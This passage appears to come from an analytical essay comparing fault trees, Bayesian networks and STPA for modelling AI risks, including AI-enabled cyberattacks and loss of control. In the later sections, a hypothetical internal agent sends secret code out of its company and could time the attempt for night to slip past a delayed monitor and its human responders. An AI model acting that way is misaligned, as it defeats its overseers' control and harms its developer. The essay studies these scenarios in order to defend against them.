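The workbook addresses Leveson's first criticism well. It requires assessors to look under every heading for cases where a model competently does something harmful, and so has not failed in any ordinary sense. They must also record their assumptions and the quality of their evidence, as Aven recommends.

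It is less clear that assessors find more hazards this way. Experts who reviewed drafts liked the method, but their reviews didn't test it. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that assessors may fixate on the workbook's examples and overlook more unusual risks.

The scoring also doesn't combine the risks of separate scenarios, which a fault tree analyst would routinely do with an OR gate. If assessors find several scenarios under one heading, the report card shows only the highest risk level among them. With thirty independent scenarios like the one above, each with a chance of 1 in 2,000, the chance that at least one occurs is about 1 in 67. That would be level 6, but the card would still show 4. A second output counts the scenarios in each band, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

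As for shared causes, the workbook covers interactions within one AI system. Wisakanto and colleagues leave correlated failures across several AI systems to future research, along with network models that could represent feedback loops. The protocol they recommend for a standard assessment includes the matrix of interactions but omits the propagation operators. People appear as malicious or careless users, and institutions mostly as victims. The taxonomy's upper levels cover a developer's release process and access controls, but not its management or safety culture.

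At publication, the workbook was an alpha version in its first user tests, and full case studies were still to come. So it can't yet pass the fourth test, which is use in ordinary practice.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

Researchers have done more quantitative work on cyberattacks than on any other AI risk, because security companies have studied them for decades and several benchmarks measure how well AI can carry them out. In an early attempt, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts considered a six-part scenario in which criminals attack a large company, but they converted benchmark scores into a probability for only one step. An estimate for one step can't show how causes combine, so it hardly addresses Leveson's criticisms about shared causes, organizations or feedback.

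Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine complete scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a major state. Each has the same overall structure:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × loss per successful attack

They estimate P(success) by dividing the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, such as gaining access to a network and moving through it. The attacker has to succeed at every step included in the scenario, which makes this an AND gate, although the researchers draw it as a Bayesian network. They use an OR where any one of several techniques would work.

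They had considered attack trees, the security profession's version of fault trees. They decided that a tree of one company's network would not represent other networks and would have required too many expert estimates.

Their treatment of shared causes is better than the critique would predict. In the network, a benchmark score sits above the steps, so a more capable AI raises the chance of success at several of them together. Suppose an attack has three steps and the attacker's AI is equally likely to be weak or strong. A weak AI succeeds at each step with probability 0.2, a strong one with probability 0.8. The average for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives:

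0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

But the same AI attempts all three steps, so the right calculation is:

0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.26

An analyst who assumed independence would have halved the risk estimate. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect in programs that tend to fail on the same hard inputs, but here it benefits the attacker. Murray and colleagues also take all the figures for each simulation run from a single expert, so a run with a pessimistic figure for one step tends to have pessimistic figures for the rest.

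### Who supplied the numbers?

The figures for a world without AI come from government agencies, security companies, news reports and case studies, and an expert reviewed each model. These sources are patchy because attackers seldom describe their failures and victims can report only the attacks they notice.

No data connect a benchmark score to an attacker's chance of success, so estimates of AI's effect rest on judgment. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A single scenario, ransomware against small companies, required 50 estimates from each expert, in two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

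On the ransomware scenario, where the two groups can be compared, the language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. After the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

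The five invented experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Their agreement offers little reassurance, because all five were the same model with different instructions, and even models from different companies share many errors.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the best AI of October 2025 seemed to lower the risk. The language model's rationale was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which may be true. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates, and this alone pulled the averages down. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They think comparisons between risks are more useful, though the espionage result suggests that even the direction of a change can be unreliable.

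On the third test, then, the models quantify causes, but most of the numbers don't come from evidence. They do no better on the second test. The researchers favored attacks that had happened before and removed unrealistic ones, which is sensible if the aim is to find data. But this means that filling in the model won't uncover a new kind of attack, and Murray and colleagues say that finding one would require a different approach.

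### What the models leave out

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set limits on acceptable risk and detect when a model approaches them. Such a network can combine benchmark results with other evidence, and it easily represents a shared cause as one item with arrows to several others. But the arrows can't form a loop, so an analyst who wants to include feedback has to draw a separate copy of the network for each time period.

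This matters for cyberattacks because defenders react. If AI doubles the number of successful attacks this year, companies will probably spend more on security next year, and criminals will then change their methods. Murray and colleagues describe this contest but don't model it. They also assume that no effective safeguards restrict attackers' use of the AI. Modeling safeguards would add one factor to the formula, the chance that an attacker gets past them.

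| | Shared causes | People | Organizations | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Within one AI system | As malicious or careless users | Mostly as victims | Mostly left to future work |
| Murray and colleagues | The AI's ability | Attackers, as numbers | As targets | Mentioned, not modeled |

Analysts could represent people and organizations better with either method, for example by adding "the security team ignores the alert" to a cyber model. But the existing models have the same omissions that Leveson criticized, even though researchers built them long after her critique appeared.

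The modelers know this. Jackson and colleagues, including the modelers Wisakanto and Murray, drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list the problems that remain unsolved. Like Apostolakis's 2003 list, theirs describes the method's weaknesses and was written by people who want the method to succeed. The open questions fall under five headings.

- **Structure:** what data to use, how to build the model, and whether to combine several models.
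- **Scope:** how much of the range of AI risks to cover, and in how much detail.
- **Evidence:** how to combine different kinds of evidence and obtain estimates from experts.
- **Validation:** how to measure a model's quality, keep track of its assumptions and update it.
- **Governance:** who should build, check and oversee the models.

These problems go well beyond a shortage of data. Rae and colleagues raised the validation problem for PRA in general. At Moerdijk, an assumption that nobody tracked led to an explosion. Jackson and colleagues add that current methods can't handle the number of variables in AI risk or the interactions between them. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modeling, but the field has not agreed on what that is.

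### STPA inside an AI company

Systems theorists have mostly studied a narrower subject, the AI agents that developers use internally. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius considers an agent that runs experiments and can read a company's secret code. Other AI models monitor its work, a human auditor inspects suspicious cases, and a "blue team" of staff maintains the controls. For each control action, Mylius asks whether it could be dangerous to omit it, take it wrongly, take it at the wrong time or continue it for the wrong duration.

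*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of prompts to help analysts find causes specific to AI. The prompts follow the control loop, from the controller's decisions and beliefs through its actuators to the process and sensors. They cover only a simple loop and do not yet fully address systems with several AI agents, AI that modifies itself, or control shared between people and AI. Harmful interactions seem most likely in those cases, so STPA has its own gaps on this subject.

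*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious of the three studies. It combines STPA with two related methods to study coding agents at an imaginary but typical AI company. The researchers used one of these, STECA, to check developers' published safety frameworks for missing parts, as they would check a design, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents named nobody responsible for reporting incidents, or for pausing or restricting the AI. One named controller could expand a deployment, but nobody was given the power to shrink it.

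None of the cyber models contains anything like this. Carlucci and colleagues note that a company may have such people without saying so publicly. Their method also can't measure how much a missing role adds to the risk, which the developer would want to know before deciding which of 50 gaps to close first.

### A late shutdown as a fault tree

One unsafe control action Mylius lists is the blue team delaying the shutdown of the deployment after the agent tries to send secret code out of the company. Carlucci and colleagues suggest why this might happen when they question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast an agent works.

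Together, these make a simple loss scenario. The agent starts to send out the code, and the alert reaches the blue team half an hour later. The monitor and the staff both perform as the company requires, and the team responds promptly, but the code has already gone.

An analyst can enter this in a tree with three events:

- E: the agent tries to send out the code.
- A: the access controls let the transfer through.
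- L: the shutdown comes too late.

code leaves the company = E and A and L

L resembles the relief valve that opens fully but is too small. Its probability depends on a comparison:

P(L) = P(time to alert + time to respond > time the agent needs)

Suppose the agent needs 20 minutes. Staff respond in 10 minutes by day and 60 at night, and a third of attempts happen at night. The company can buy a faster monitor, hire a night shift that responds as quickly as the day staff, or do both.

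| Time to alert | Night shift | Chance that the shutdown is too late |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | No | 1 |
| 30 minutes | Yes | 1 |
| 5 minutes | No | 1 in 3 |
| 5 minutes | Yes | 0 |

The night shift is a waste of money until the monitor is faster. That is hard to see from a list of unsafe control actions, which is a good reason to draw the tree after doing the STPA, as nuclear engineers do in their hybrid methods.

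The 1 in 3 chance depends on the agent not choosing when to act. An agent that wanted to avoid detection and knew the staff's hours would wait until night, which would bring the chance back to 1. The probability of E is even harder to estimate, for the same reasons that any model's rare behavior is hard to estimate.

Other findings are harder to represent in a tree. Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM, a method for studying how everyday work varies, and found that ordinary variation could gradually weaken safeguards and make them less independent. An analyst could raise the probabilities of A and L to reflect this, but would first need a way to measure the decline.

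### Has anyone compared them?

None of these studies ran both kinds of method on the same AI system. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, but the comparison is with the workshops and expert discussions that AI companies describe in their safety frameworks. That is a weak baseline, and a fault tree might also improve on it.

Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees and event trees but rejected them without trying them. They objected that the methods trace accidents to the failure of individual parts and need a clear triggering event. The 1981 handbook had already answered the first objection. The second is a fair criticism of event trees, but a fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome and needs no trigger.

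Their case against quantifying the risk of loss of control is stronger. There is no agreed way to divide loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has ever occurred, and tests of how models tend to behave are too immature to supply the inputs. PRA analysts routinely estimate the probability of rare accidents from data on more common events, so the lack of past catastrophes would not matter much by itself, but here they would lack data on the more common events as well.

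Jakub Kryś, of the research organization SaferAI, is an author of both the cyber models and the 2026 study that set fault trees aside. A direct comparison of fault trees and STPA would not be hard to arrange, because Mylius has published the scenario. One group could draw a fault tree for "the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders" without seeing the list of unsafe control actions, while another repeated the STPA. Each method would need several teams, because Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts using STPA to find different hazards.
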